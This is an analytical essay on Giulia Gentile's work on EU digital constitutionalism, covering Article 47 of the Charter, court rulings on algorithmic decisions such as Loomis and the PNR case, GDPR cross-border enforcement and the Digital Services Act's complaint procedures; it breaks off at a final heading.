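# Giulia Gentile on digital constitutionalism and the rule of law in the European Union

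## Article 47 of the EU Charter and the idea of digital constitutionalism

Giulia Gentile is a lecturer at Essex Law School who writes on the constitutional law of the European Union (EU), especially how it should limit the power that companies and public authorities exercise through digital technology. Judging by the list in the University of Essex's *Dr Giulia Gentile*, her earlier publications are mostly about the right to go to court and what makes EU law effective. They include two volumes on Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which she edited with Bonelli and Eliantonio. From 2022, she increasingly wrote about data protection, online platforms and AI in the justice system. Both bodies of work rest on the idea that people must be able to understand a decision that affects them and challenge it before an independent court, whether an official, a company or an algorithm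 made it.

Most of the legal tools in the later work come from the earlier work, and they need some explaining.

### What the Charter guarantees, and against whom

The EU rests on treaties between its member states. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) is the EU's catalogue of rights and has been binding since 2009. Under Article 51, it binds the EU's institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, and the member states "only when they are implementing Union law". A German authority must therefore respect the Charter when it applies EU data protection law, but on a purely national matter it must look to the German constitution instead. Article 51 adds that the Charter gives the EU no new powers. The article does not list private companies among those bound by the Charter, which is a problem when companies hold much of the power that a constitution is supposed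 to limit.

Article 47 gives anyone whose rights under EU law are violated the right to an effective remedy before a tribunal. The hearing must be fair, public and held within a reasonable time. The tribunal must be independent, impartial and already established by law, so that nobody can set up a special court for a particular case. People may have a lawyer, and those who cannot afford one get legal aid if they would otherwise have no effective access to justice.

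FRA's *Article 47*, a web page of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reproduces this text with the official explanations from the drafting of the Charter. The explanations are not law, but they help in interpreting the Charter. According to them, most of the wording comes from the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty of 1950, but EU protection goes further in two places. Article 47 guarantees a remedy before a court, while the Convention requires only "a national authority", which need not be a court. Article 47 also guarantees a fair hearing for every right under EU law, while the Convention's rule covers only criminal charges and disputes about civil rights and obligations. Someone with an EU-law complaint against a public office can therefore take it to a judge without first showing that the dispute counts as civil or criminal.

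The Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court of Justice), which has the final say on what EU law means, recognised the right as a general principle in *Johnston* in 1986, before the Charter existed. The explanations also cite *Heylens*, decided a year later. Heylens was a Belgian football trainer working in France, where the ministry refused to recognise his Belgian diploma, relying on a committee opinion that gave no reasons. The Court held that people in this position must be able to learn the reasons for a refusal, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it is worth going to court. An effective remedy therefore already required information about the decision as well as access to a court.

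### From the right to a court to the independence of courts

The wider principle, which lawyers call effective judicial protection, is that people must be able to enforce their rights under EU law before a court. It appears in both the Treaty on European Union and the Charter. In *Commission v Poland (Independence of the Supreme Court)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained how the provisions fit together. Article 2 of the Treaty lists the rule of law among the EU's founding values. Article 19(1) turns that value into a duty for member states to provide remedies sufficient for effective legal protection in the fields that EU law covers. Article 47 of the Charter sets out what that protection must include, including an independent tribunal.

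In *In Courts We Trust*, a speech given in a personal capacity, Koen Lenaerts (2026), the president of the Court of Justice, describes how Article 19(1) and Article 47 differ in reach for judges. To rely on Article 47, a judge, like anyone else, needs an EU right of their own at stake. Two Polish judges, for example, complained of age discrimination. Article 19(1) requires no such right and protects judges if their court may have to rule on questions of EU law. The protection applies even in cases unrelated to the EU, because a court cannot in practice be independent only when it hears EU cases.

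The Court of Justice had taken this step in 2018, in a case that an association of Portuguese judges brought over pay cuts at the national Court of Auditors. It held that Article 19(1) applied but ruled against the judges, because the cuts were general, proportionate and temporary, and did not threaten judicial independence.

On 3 April 2018, a new Polish law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, including for judges already in office. The European Commission counted 27 of the 72 judges as affected, among them the First President, whose six-year term under the Polish constitution ran until April 2020. A judge who wanted to stay could ask the President of the Republic for another three years, and later for three more. The Commission, which can sue member states for breaches of EU law, took Poland to the Court of Justice.

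Poland, with Hungary's support, replied that the organisation of national courts is a matter for the member states alone, and that the retirement rules did not implement any EU law. It also argued that the new limit matched the general retirement age, and that 17 of the 27 judges had taken office between 1990 and 2002, when the limit for Supreme Court judges was also 65. The last point has some force for those 17 judges, but it does not explain why the President should choose which of them could stay.

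The Court accepted that member states have the power to organise their own courts but held that they must respect EU law when they do so. On the merits, it started from the principle that judges stay in office until their retirement age or the end of their term, unless compelling reasons justify a proportionate exception. Its press release, *The Polish legislation concerning the lowering of the retirement age of judges* (2019), lists the Court's reasons for doubting Poland's stated aims: the explanatory memorandum to the draft law, the number of judges affected, the shortened term of the First President and the new discretion of the President of the Republic.

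That discretion shows most clearly what the Court means by judicial independence, which has an external and an internal side. Externally, a court must be free from instructions and pressure from any source. Internally, its judges must keep an equal distance from the parties and have no interest in the outcome beyond the correct application of the law. The Court found that the discretion raised reasonable doubts about both. A judge approaching 65 had a motive not to displease the President, which is external pressure, and if that judge was also hearing a case against the state, the distance from the two parties was no longer equal.

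The rules themselves must dispel reasonable doubt in people's minds, a standard that Lenaerts calls the test of appearances, so nobody had to prove that the President had put pressure on a judge. Under this test the Court looks at a rule's wording, how it works in practice and why the legislature adopted it. Several factors can together amount to a breach even if none would be enough alone. In Poland's case the Court of Justice objected that no objective and verifiable criterion governed the President's decision, that the President did not have to give reasons, and that no court could review the decision. These objections would still make sense if software made the decision, which is one reason why case law about judges' careers is useful to someone writing about algorithms. The case law also has implications for the use of AI in the courts themselves.

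By the time of the judgment, in June 2019, Poland had already repealed the provisions and said it had kept or reinstated the judges. The Court still ruled, because it assesses an infringement as things stood when the Commission's deadline for compliance expired. Bogdanowicz and Taborowski, in *How to Save a Supreme Court in a Rule of Law Crisis*, describe it as the first ruling in a case brought by the Commission that a member state had infringed judicial independence under Article 19(1). Kirst recounts a separate case about Poland's ordinary courts, where the Minister for Justice decided which judges could stay on. The Court again found that such discretion undermined both aspects of the judges' independence.

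Poland's objection about competence retains some force. The Court of Justice was formally right to say that the EU takes over no national power when it holds states to their obligations, but a parliament that wants to change when its country's judges retire now has to meet a standard set by the Court. Lenaerts concedes the need to balance a reading of the rule of law that would leave no room for national diversity against one that would empty the concept of substance.

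### Digital constitutionalism

All of this law concerns public power. Digital constitutionalism is the use of constitutional rights and principles to limit both public and private power in the digital environment. Limiting private power is the new part, since constitutions have traditionally bound the state because it could imprison or censor people. A large online platform cannot imprison anyone, but it can decide what millions of people get to read and on what terms they may speak.

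Giovanni De Gregorio, in *The Rise of Digital Constitutionalism in the European Union* (2020), describes EU policy as a sequence of phases. The first, digital liberalism, began at the end of the 1990s. The EU regulated the internet lightly because it feared that strict rules would slow the growth of its internal market just as the new technologies were taking off. The second phase was judicial activism. With the Charter in place as the EU's bill of rights and private actors online raising new problems, the Court of Justice shifted the emphasis from economic freedoms, such as the freedom to provide services across borders, to fundamental rights. In the third phase, digital constitutionalism proper, legislators began to write the Court's case law into statute and to limit the powers of platforms. De Gregorio expected a fourth phase, in which the EU would try to extend its constitutional values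 beyond its borders.

Two pressures drive the sequence in this account. Digital technology strained rights such as freedom of expression and data protection, and it left companies performing what De Gregorio calls "quasi-public functions". The second pressure is more distinctive, because a newspaper can also damage someone's privacy but does not run the platform on which everyone else publishes.

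Oreste Pollicino, like De Gregorio, gives courts a major role in his account of digital constitutionalism. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, credits both with showing how courts, especially European ones, extended guarantees designed for the physical world to the online one. Her chapter appears in the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*, which De Gregorio and Pollicino edited with Peggy Valcke, and she has written with each of them elsewhere. She works within this school of thought, and her disagreements with it are mostly about emphasis.

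Gentile uses the term "diagonal" for the relation between an individual and a powerful technology company when courts hold the company to duties that resemble those of a public authority. Constitutional guarantees traditionally applied to vertical relations, between the state and the individual, and had little to do with horizontal relations between private parties. The diagonal relation is neither of these, because the company is private, like the individual, but its power in the digital environment places it above the individual.

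Her main example is *Google Spain*, the 2014 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a search engine must, under certain conditions, remove links from the results of a search for a person's name. Gentile reads it as a sign that courts are willing to impose duties on private companies to protect fundamental rights. She sees a similar development in disputes over the removal of online content, citing a German case against Facebook. Her reading of *Google Spain* is fair, but the Court based Google's duty on EU data protection legislation, which it interpreted in the light of the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection, rather than applying the Charter to Google directly.

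Courts that read rights broadly have long been accused of replacing the rule of law with rule by judges, and Gentile notes that critics have already remarked on their "pro-active" role in digital matters. She answers that judges have partly made up for legislators' inaction on AI, though she grants that a judgment settles only one case, while legislation protects everybody. Her point about inaction was stronger when she wrote the chapter in early 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

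Gentile argues that scholars have explored digital constitutionalism as it applies to private companies but have said less about public bodies, which are also digitising the way they exercise power. One of her examples is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, with which the EU is automating the authorisation of travel. In her view, how courts deal with such systems will settle the boundaries of the "digital state". Her footnotes cite Jennifer Cobbe on judicial review of automated decisions in the public sector and Karen Yeung on data analytics in public administration, so the subject had received some attention, but the constitutional literature had focused on platforms.

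Article 51 already covers public authorities when they apply EU law, so the Charter binds them without a diagonal extension. The difficulty is getting a remedy. Gentile points out that people are entitled to challenge a measure that affects them when it involves automated decision-making, meaning the use of an algorithm to make or largely determine a decision about a person. But they can hardly ever get access to the algorithm or an explanation of what it did. Heylens had the same problem with the French ministry in the 1980s, although a committee there could have explained its decision.

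## Four court judgments on algorithms

In the second half of her Handbook chapter, Gentile looks at courts as regulators of algorithms. She sorts their judgments into two groups. Some courts treat the algorithm as just another tool that people use and give it no special scrutiny, while others permit it only with legal safeguards, the approach she prefers. She puts one American judgment in the first group and three European ones in the second.

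### A risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report that the court ordered before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a program that rates an offender's risk of committing further crimes from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge nevertheless cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

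Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the scores were accurate. He also argued that the scores violated his right to an individual sentence because they described a group, and that they took his gender into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could see the scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his history that came with them. A judge who weighs a score alongside other information still passes an individual sentence. On gender, the court accepted that men reoffend more often on average, so a program that ignored gender would misjudge both sexes.

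But the court also ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals. The warning must also state that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

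Gentile criticises the court for allowing the tool despite recognising its defects. The court cited an analysis in which black defendants were far more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated as high risk, but it applied no strict scrutiny and provided no safeguard against the secrecy. She is right about the secrecy, because a warning to the judge does not help the defendant challenge the score. However, her summary wrongly says that COMPAS tends to give high scores to people who have committed no offence. The court's example was someone with no violent offence who scores high on the violence scale.

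Gentile writes that the court also assumed the outcome would have been the same without the algorithm. In fact the sentencing judge had said so, but only at a later hearing, after Loomis had challenged the sentence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson's concurring opinion supports Gentile's argument better than anything Gentile quotes. Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

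### Decisions made by algorithm alone

In 2018 France adapted its data protection law to the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data. One provision let public authorities make decisions about individuals based solely on an algorithm. A group of senators challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which can review laws before they come into force. They argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation. They also argued that officials using a self-learning algorithm, which can rewrite its own rules, would not know which rules had produced the decision.

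The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision because of the conditions attached to it. The authority must fix the rules and criteria in advance. It must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, if they ask, explain the main points of how it works. Anyone who appeals to the authority gets a new decision that does not rest on the algorithm alone, and a court can later require the authority to disclose the algorithm's characteristics. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to people, clearly and in detail, how it handled their case.

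The Council drew two exclusions from these conditions. An algorithm may not be the sole basis for a decision if the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a legally protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Gentile lists several of the conditions but neither exclusion, though the exclusions are the best evidence for her reading. Under the first, a program as secret as COMPAS could not decide an administrative matter in France by itself.

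Gentile considers it important that the French safeguards were set out in legislation, whereas the Wisconsin court drew up its own list. Legislators therefore deserve some of the credit. An amendment introduced in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, described the duty to explain in almost the same words the Council later used. Its explanatory note gave deep learning as an example of algorithms that officials cannot explain.

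In 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to place teachers under a special hiring plan. It assigned the claimants, who taught in upper secondary schools, to subjects and school levels they had never taught, in provinces far from home. Weeks later, in the next phase of the plan, teachers ranked below them got the subjects they wanted in their home province. The claimants complained that no official had assessed their individual situations and that nobody knew how the algorithm worked.

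They lost at first instance but won before Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato. In *Cons. Stato Sez. VI, Sent., (ud. 06/12/2018) 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), the court wanted to encourage automation for large numbers of standard applications that call for no discretion, since software is fast and rules out an official's negligence or bad faith. But the software applies a rule that people wrote, and the court treated that rule as an administrative act in mathematical form, subject to the usual principles of transparency, reasonableness and proportionality.

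The rule must therefore be knowable, including who wrote it and how, what priorities it sets and which data it uses. An explanation has to translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can read. Judges must also be able to review the whole process, including how the algorithm was built, what data was entered and whether the result was reasonable. In the teachers' case, the court held that the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts. The results also looked illogical and seemed to conflict with the statute, which required the ministry to go through each teacher's preferences in order.

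Gentile reports the holding accurately, and she approves of the court for examining what the algorithm had done instead of presuming it was correct. The judgment is less helpful for more complex systems. The court mentions deep learning only in connection with testing and updating. Someone could write out a placement algorithm's rules in Italian, but the court does not discuss systems that nobody can translate into a legal rule. Under its reasoning, such systems would presumably be unlawful.

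### How opacity can defeat the right to a remedy

The Court of Justice addressed self-learning systems in 2022, in a case about airline passengers' data. An EU directive requires airlines to pass on booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), to help fight terrorism and serious crime. Software then compares the data with databases and with criteria meant to pick out suspicious travellers. In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a human rights association, asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul Belgium's PNR law, and that court referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. According to *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation*, Belgian law allows associations to bring such challenges without an affected individual. This is useful here because passengers may never learn that a program has flagged them.

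The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), stresses that the powers must be limited to what is strictly necessary. For example, a member state may not extend the system to flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat. The Court's reasoning on algorithms relied largely on the directive's requirement that the criteria be "pre-determined". As quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court ruled out machine learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review".

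The Court added that the opacity of AI might deprive people of their right to a remedy under Article 47. The Court put this briefly, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose a program marks a passenger as a match and the authorities act on it. The passenger needs to know the reason to decide whether to go to court, as Heylens did when the French ministry rejected his diploma. With a self-learning system, it might be "impossible to understand the reason" for the match, and officials then could not explain the match to the passenger or check it properly. The passenger could still sue before an independent court, but would have nothing specific to contest. The judge would have no reasons to test against the law, and so could not establish whether the match was justified.

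The Court held that the authorities may keep the criteria secret at the administrative stage, provided that the person can understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the person, unless that would threaten state security.

Gentile reads the judgment as indicating that the opacity of automated decision-making may "intrinsically" be contrary to Article 47. Her reading is broader than the Court's statement, which concerned self-learning systems. The Court accepted automated matching against fixed criteria.

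### How well the division holds

Gentile prefers the second group because it protects people better. A court that regards the algorithm as a mere tool may leave people to prove how it harmed them, which is hard without access to it. This view also reinforces people's bias towards trusting machines. The European courts avoided these problems by applying existing fundamental rights and administrative law.

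I would separate Gentile's two groups of cases by what happens when nobody can explain the algorithm, rather than by how seriously a court takes the risk. In Wisconsin, the judge gets a warning and may still use the score. In France, the algorithm may not decide alone, in Italy the procedure is invalid, and under the PNR Directive the authorities may not use a self-learning system at all. The outcomes of the cases do not match the two groups, since the French Council upheld the law before it and the Court of Justice upheld the directive, while the Wisconsin court imposed new disclosure duties. The Wisconsin court also discussed the studies for and against COMPAS at some length, so it is not quite right that it understated the risks.

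The four cases differ in their facts as well as in the courts' attitudes. In Wisconsin a human judge made the decision with the score as one factor, whereas the French and Italian courts dealt with decisions that an algorithm made alone. The French exclusions would therefore not have helped Loomis, and an authority could try to avoid them by having an official approve whatever the algorithm proposes. The Court of Justice made this harder under the GDPR in December 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Gentile suggests that the second approach is becoming dominant worldwide, but three European judgments are weak evidence for that.

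### Reasons and explanations

Article 41 of the Charter, on good administration, applies whether or not an official signs the decision. Gentile wrote about it with Melanie Fink of Leiden Law School in a 2023 essay for the Digital Freedom Fund's *Digital Rights are Charter Rights*. The article obliges the administration to give reasons clear enough for the person to judge whether the decision is sound and for a court to review it. Fink and Gentile imagine someone refused entry to the EU because an AI system classed them as a security risk. If the officer cannot tell which factors led to the classification, the only reason the officer can give is that the AI system produced it, and Fink and Gentile argue that this falls short of Article 41.

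Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions and bodies. National authorities that apply EU law come under a general principle of good administration, which also requires them to give reasons. Fink and Gentile left open whether the right, or the values behind it, could extend to private companies with quasi-public power. They considered Article 41 and the general principle the strongest basis for demanding reasons from EU public authorities, partly because the draft AI Act, unlike the final one, gave affected people no right to an explanation.

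*Loomis* illustrates a weakness in the duty to give reasons. Officials can write reasons that sound complete without the score, and it is hard to find out afterwards how much the score counted. Fink and Gentile point to another difficulty with compensation. The EU is liable only for sufficiently serious breaches, and the Court of Justice has treated reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment as relevant to how serious the breach is. If the same applies to reliance on an AI system, claimants will have little chance of winning damages.

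Gentile's reservation about courts is that a judgment settles only one case, while legislation protects everybody. The Italian litigation fits this view, since in December 2019 the Consiglio di Stato had to rule on another algorithm, which the same ministry had used to transfer teachers. The reservation applies less to the French decision, which concerns every authority that uses the provision, or to *Ligue des droits humains*, because courts throughout the EU must follow the Court of Justice's reading of the directive. But both of these courts could rule only after someone brought a challenge.

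Legislation in turn depends on courts to interpret it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it did. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. Showing how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The explanation must enable people to contest the decision, which was also the point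 of *Heylens*.

The Court also dealt with trade secrets, the obstacle Loomis had faced. A company that invokes one must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking access. National law may not rule out access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Under such a procedure, a Wisconsin judge could have seen how COMPAS weighed its factors, even if Loomis could not.

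## Personal data and online platforms under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act

Many disputes about personal data or deleted posts never reach a court, and in most of those that do, someone else has already made a decision. Under the GDPR, a national data protection authority typically makes this first decision. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online platforms and other intermediaries, the platform that deleted the post makes it. Gentile has written about both laws and asks how far Article 47, and due process more generally, should apply at this early stage.

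### How a complaint crosses a border

Independent authorities in each member state enforce the GDPR. Under the earlier data protection directive, several authorities could investigate a company for the same conduct, each by its own standards, so companies had a reason to look for a lenient authority. The GDPR introduced a "one-stop shop" for cross-border cases, in which a single lead authority runs the investigation and the others contribute.

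Suppose a woman in Vienna complains to the Austrian data protection authority about a social network whose main EU establishment is in Dublin. The Austrian authority must inform the Irish one without delay. If the Irish authority takes the case as lead authority, it investigates under Irish procedural rules and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including the Austrian one. Any of them can object, but the objection must show that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights or to the free flow of data.

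If the Irish authority rejects such an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, an EU body made up of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, and the Irish authority must base its final decision on the Board's. The Irish authority then informs the company of the outcome, and the Austrian authority informs the complainant.

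Gentile and Lynskey (2022), in *Deficient by Design?*, found four flaws in this procedure. National procedural rules differ, the lead authority has too much influence, the parties have too few rights, and national enforcement policies differ so much that the law does not apply equally across the EU. Orla Lynskey is a data protection scholar who was then Gentile's colleague at the London School of Economics.

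### What complainants and companies lack

The woman in Vienna has no guaranteed right to take part in the Irish proceedings. She can give information to the Austrian authority, which may pass it on, but she may hear nothing until there is a decision. Neither she nor the company has a right to be heard by the Board. Gentile and Lynskey do not object to this where the Board relies only on points that the parties could address before the lead authority, but they note that the Board sometimes relies on other points.

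She may also have trouble working out where to sue. Anyone who sues a data protection authority must do so in that authority's country. The GDPR therefore has the local authority notify complainants when their complaint fails, so that they can sue at home. But the local notice might be a formality, while the real reasoning is in the decision that the Irish authority sent to the company, and it is unclear whether she would then have to sue in Ireland. She has the same problem if the Irish authority does nothing, or if it upholds her complaint but orders too little. Gentile and Lynskey doubt that this arrangement gives complainants the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees. Suing the Board is harder still, because people to whom it did not address its decision must meet a very strict test by showing that the decision concerns them directly and individually.

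Companies also have grievances. WhatsApp challenged a decision of the Board, arguing in part that the Board had disregarded its right to be heard. When other authorities use their emergency powers, a company may face parallel proceedings and perhaps be punished twice for the same offence, which the Charter forbids. Gentile and Lynskey add that GDPR fines may be severe enough to count as criminal penalties under the European Convention on Human Rights, in which case companies could demand stronger procedural guarantees. Still, a procedure with so many stages in so many countries suits large technology companies better than private complainants.

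### Whether the fault lies in the design

The Board's first binding decision, in 2020, concerned Twitter. The Irish authority had limited its inquiry to the GDPR's rules on notifying data breaches. Other authorities believed that Twitter had also violated rules such as those on the confidentiality of data, but the file did not contain enough material for the Board to say whether they were right. The German side suggested a fine of between €7.3 million and €22 million, but the Irish authority imposed one of €450,000.

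Ireland had many critics at the time, including the European Parliament. An Irish parliamentary committee reported in 2021 that the country's authority had issued only 4 decisions in the 196 cases it led, while Austria had issued 852 and Spain 700. The Irish figure covers only cross-border cases in which Ireland was the lead authority, so the comparison is not fair. Gentile and Lynskey say that reliable comparative data do not exist.

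They call these defects of design because replacing a slow authority with a diligent one would not remove them. The GDPR lets the lead authority alone define the scope of an investigation and largely lets it set the fine. It also leaves the complainant's role to national law. When the Irish authority asked for more information about complaints from non-profit organisations that the Norwegian and Czech authorities had already accepted, it was applying Irish rules, as the system allows.

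The argument that the procedure is badly designed is weaker for some flaws than for others. The article attributes many shortcomings to how the authorities and the Board apply the procedure. For instance, the Board could have demanded further investigation in the Twitter case. In the next case, on WhatsApp, the fine rose fourfold after the Board intervened, so the other authorities have some influence on fines. The strongest evidence of bad design is the complainant's position, because even a well-meaning Irish authority could not give her an enforceable right to be heard or access to a court in her own country.

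National policy creates a separate problem because some authorities prefer to settle complaints amicably. Settling saves money and may get the complainant a quicker result, but a settled case may never produce a draft decision. Without one, the other authorities have no say and the complainant has no finding to use in a claim for damages. Some authorities have looked for ways around the one-stop shop. The French authority, for example, fined Google under the EU's separate rules on electronic privacy, which the one-stop shop does not cover.

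Gentile and Lynskey thought authorities could fix much of this by cooperating better, and treated new procedural legislation as a fallback. The EU adopted such legislation in November 2025, in a regulation that applies from April 2027. It sets common rules on which complaints are admissible and requires the lead authority to send the others an early summary of the key issues. The lead authority normally has 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Complainants and companies can comment on the preliminary findings.

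These changes address the narrow inquiry in the Twitter case, the long delays and the complainant's lack of a say. But they keep the lead authority and the rule that people must sue an authority in its own country. Brito Bastos and Pałka (2023), in *Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?*, had proposed going further by centralising enforcement in cases of common European concern.

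### Is the right to data protection too broad?

Some critics think the GDPR attempts too much, an objection that better procedure will not resolve. Gentile responds to them in *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection* (2025), where she compares their criticisms to those that scholars such as Eric Posner and Samuel Moyn have made of human rights in general. She grants that many of the critics' points are valid, but she wants to separate objections to particular rules from a general hostility to rights.

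The most practical criticism is that the GDPR has become a "law of everything". Almost any activity now involves personal data, authorities lack the staff and money to deal with every complaint, and individuals cannot keep track of what happens to their data. Lynskey has argued that protection cannot be both complete and effective. Gentile replies that the same breadth allows the law to reach powerful companies, and that a right, such as the right to vote or to paid leave, does not lose its value because some people never use it. This comparison answers the claim that nobody cares about privacy, but it does not answer Lynskey, because a data protection authority may be unable to deal with the complaints it already has, while polling stations can cope even if everyone votes.

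Others object that data protection too often prevails over competing rights, especially freedom of expression, and that the EU imposes its own balance on the rest of the world. Gentile answers the first objection by saying that fundamental rights offer a way to reason about such conflicts. She answers the second by pointing out that data crosses borders and that people in the EU need protection when their data does. That is a good reason for the EU to apply its law abroad, but it doesn't explain why people in other countries should accept Europe's balance between privacy and free speech.

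A third group holds that the GDPR leaves the business of collecting data intact and only adds paperwork. They argue that companies fill in impact assessments as a formality and that users click through consent banners that steer them towards agreeing. Gentile answers that procedures create a dialogue in which authorities and, to some extent, individuals can look into what companies do, and that this leads to better rules over time. She borrows the idea from Gráinne de Búrca, who sees the value of human rights in the repeated engagement they bring about.

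Gentile accepts that dialogue may not lead to a fair result when one side has far better lawyers. Another difficulty, which she mentions only in passing, is that her main examples of dialogue are the GDPR's procedures for cross-border cases, which she and Lynskey had criticised for excluding complainants. Until the new regulation applies, the dialogue is mostly between authorities and companies.

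### The case against digital constitutionalism

Terzis (2024), in *Against digital constitutionalism*, extends the objection about business models to the whole school of thought to which Gentile belongs. He rejects the comparison between users and citizens because users can only accept a company's terms or leave, whereas citizens can organise to change their constitution. In his view, users may argue about whether a cookie banner complies with the GDPR, but not about whether apps should track them at all.

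Terzis also argues that technology companies became powerful with the law's help, not because the law was absent. For example, the European Commission allowed Google to buy the advertising company DoubleClick, and the GDPR recognises direct marketing as a legitimate reason to process personal data. He sees large technology companies as a recent part of the much longer history of multinational corporations, whose power the law helped to create. Constitutional language could make that power look legitimate without reducing it.

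Gentile's chapter does not discuss Terzis, but her reply partly covers his argument. Rights can affect the conditions on which these companies operate, as well as regulate their banners. In the two *Schrems* judgments, which began with an Austrian activist's complaint about Facebook, the Court of Justice struck down the arrangements under which companies sent personal data from the EU to the United States, in part because people had no effective remedy there. And if law helped to build these companies' power, as Terzis says, legislators can also use it to take some of that power away.

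But Gentile has no answer to Terzis's point about who decides. Her dialogue starts after a company has designed its product and begun collecting data, and it concerns whether the company follows the rules. It gives users no say over what companies build. Terzis would like users to have that say, though he concedes that the companies would not allow it. He also offers more of a research programme than a set of rules to replace the GDPR.

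### What happens to a removed post

People who complain about a platform are in a different position, because the platform itself makes the first decision on the complaint. The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 mainly set out when platforms were liable for illegal content, and people who wanted a remedy had to go to a court or another outside body. The DSA requires platforms to provide a complaint procedure themselves. In *Between Online and Offline Due Process* (2025), Gentile compares that procedure with what Article 47 and the related case law require of courts and authorities.

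Suppose Ana, a nurse, posts a video of an overcrowded emergency ward, and the platform removes it because a patient is recognisable and its terms forbid such images. Under Article 17 of the DSA, the platform must give Ana a statement of reasons that includes the facts behind the decision and whether it acted on someone's notice or on its own initiative. The statement must be clear and specific enough for her to challenge the removal. Gentile finds this duty remarkably close to the one that binds public authorities, and its purpose is the same as in *Heylens*, the case of the football trainer. However, Gentile warns that a platform may be unable to explain a removal properly if it relied on an opaque algorithm.

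Article 16 lets people report illegal content to the platform. Gentile misreads it as a duty to notify users whose content the platform is restricting. The details she lists, such as a name and email address, are those that the person submitting the notice has to provide. The first thing Ana is sure to receive is therefore the statement of reasons, which may not arrive until the video is gone.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives Ana at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint promptly and diligently, and must restore the video if it broke neither the law nor the platform's terms. Gentile compares this to the right to a decision within a reasonable time. But she sees two serious shortcomings. The platform is judging its own decision, so it cannot be as independent as a court must be. Ana also gets no hearing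 before the removal, and a video about a hospital crisis may have lost most of its value by the time it is restored.

Removing content without a prior hearing departs less from ordinary due process than Gentile suggests. Courts can issue urgent orders before hearing the other side, as long as that side can contest them soon afterwards. If a video exposes a patient's illness, the patient has a strong interest in having it removed quickly. Whether the DSA is fair to Ana depends largely on how quickly and carefully the platform handles her complaint.

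*The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age* (De Gregorio and Demková, 2024) describes a safeguard that Gentile's chapter leaves out. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not make them by automated means alone. If software removed Ana's video, software alone cannot confirm the removal. The staff are still not independent of the platform, but their supervision reduces the risk of repeating the same error.

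If the platform rejects the complaint, Ana can turn to an out-of-court settlement body under Article 21. National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms. A body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. Gentile mentions Article 21 only in a footnote, although it is the DSA's main answer to her concern about platforms judging themselves. It is not a complete answer because, as De Gregorio and Demková point out, the decision does not bind the platform, which may also refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved.

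Ana can go to court at any stage, and only a court can give her a binding ruling against the platform. The DSA lets her seek compensation if the platform breached its duties and she suffered a loss, but it mostly leaves court proceedings to national law. Tech Policy Press' *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* contrasts this with the GDPR, which explicitly provides for court challenges. The cost of a lawsuit over a single video will often be out of proportion to what Ana could win.

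### Does Article 47 bind platforms?

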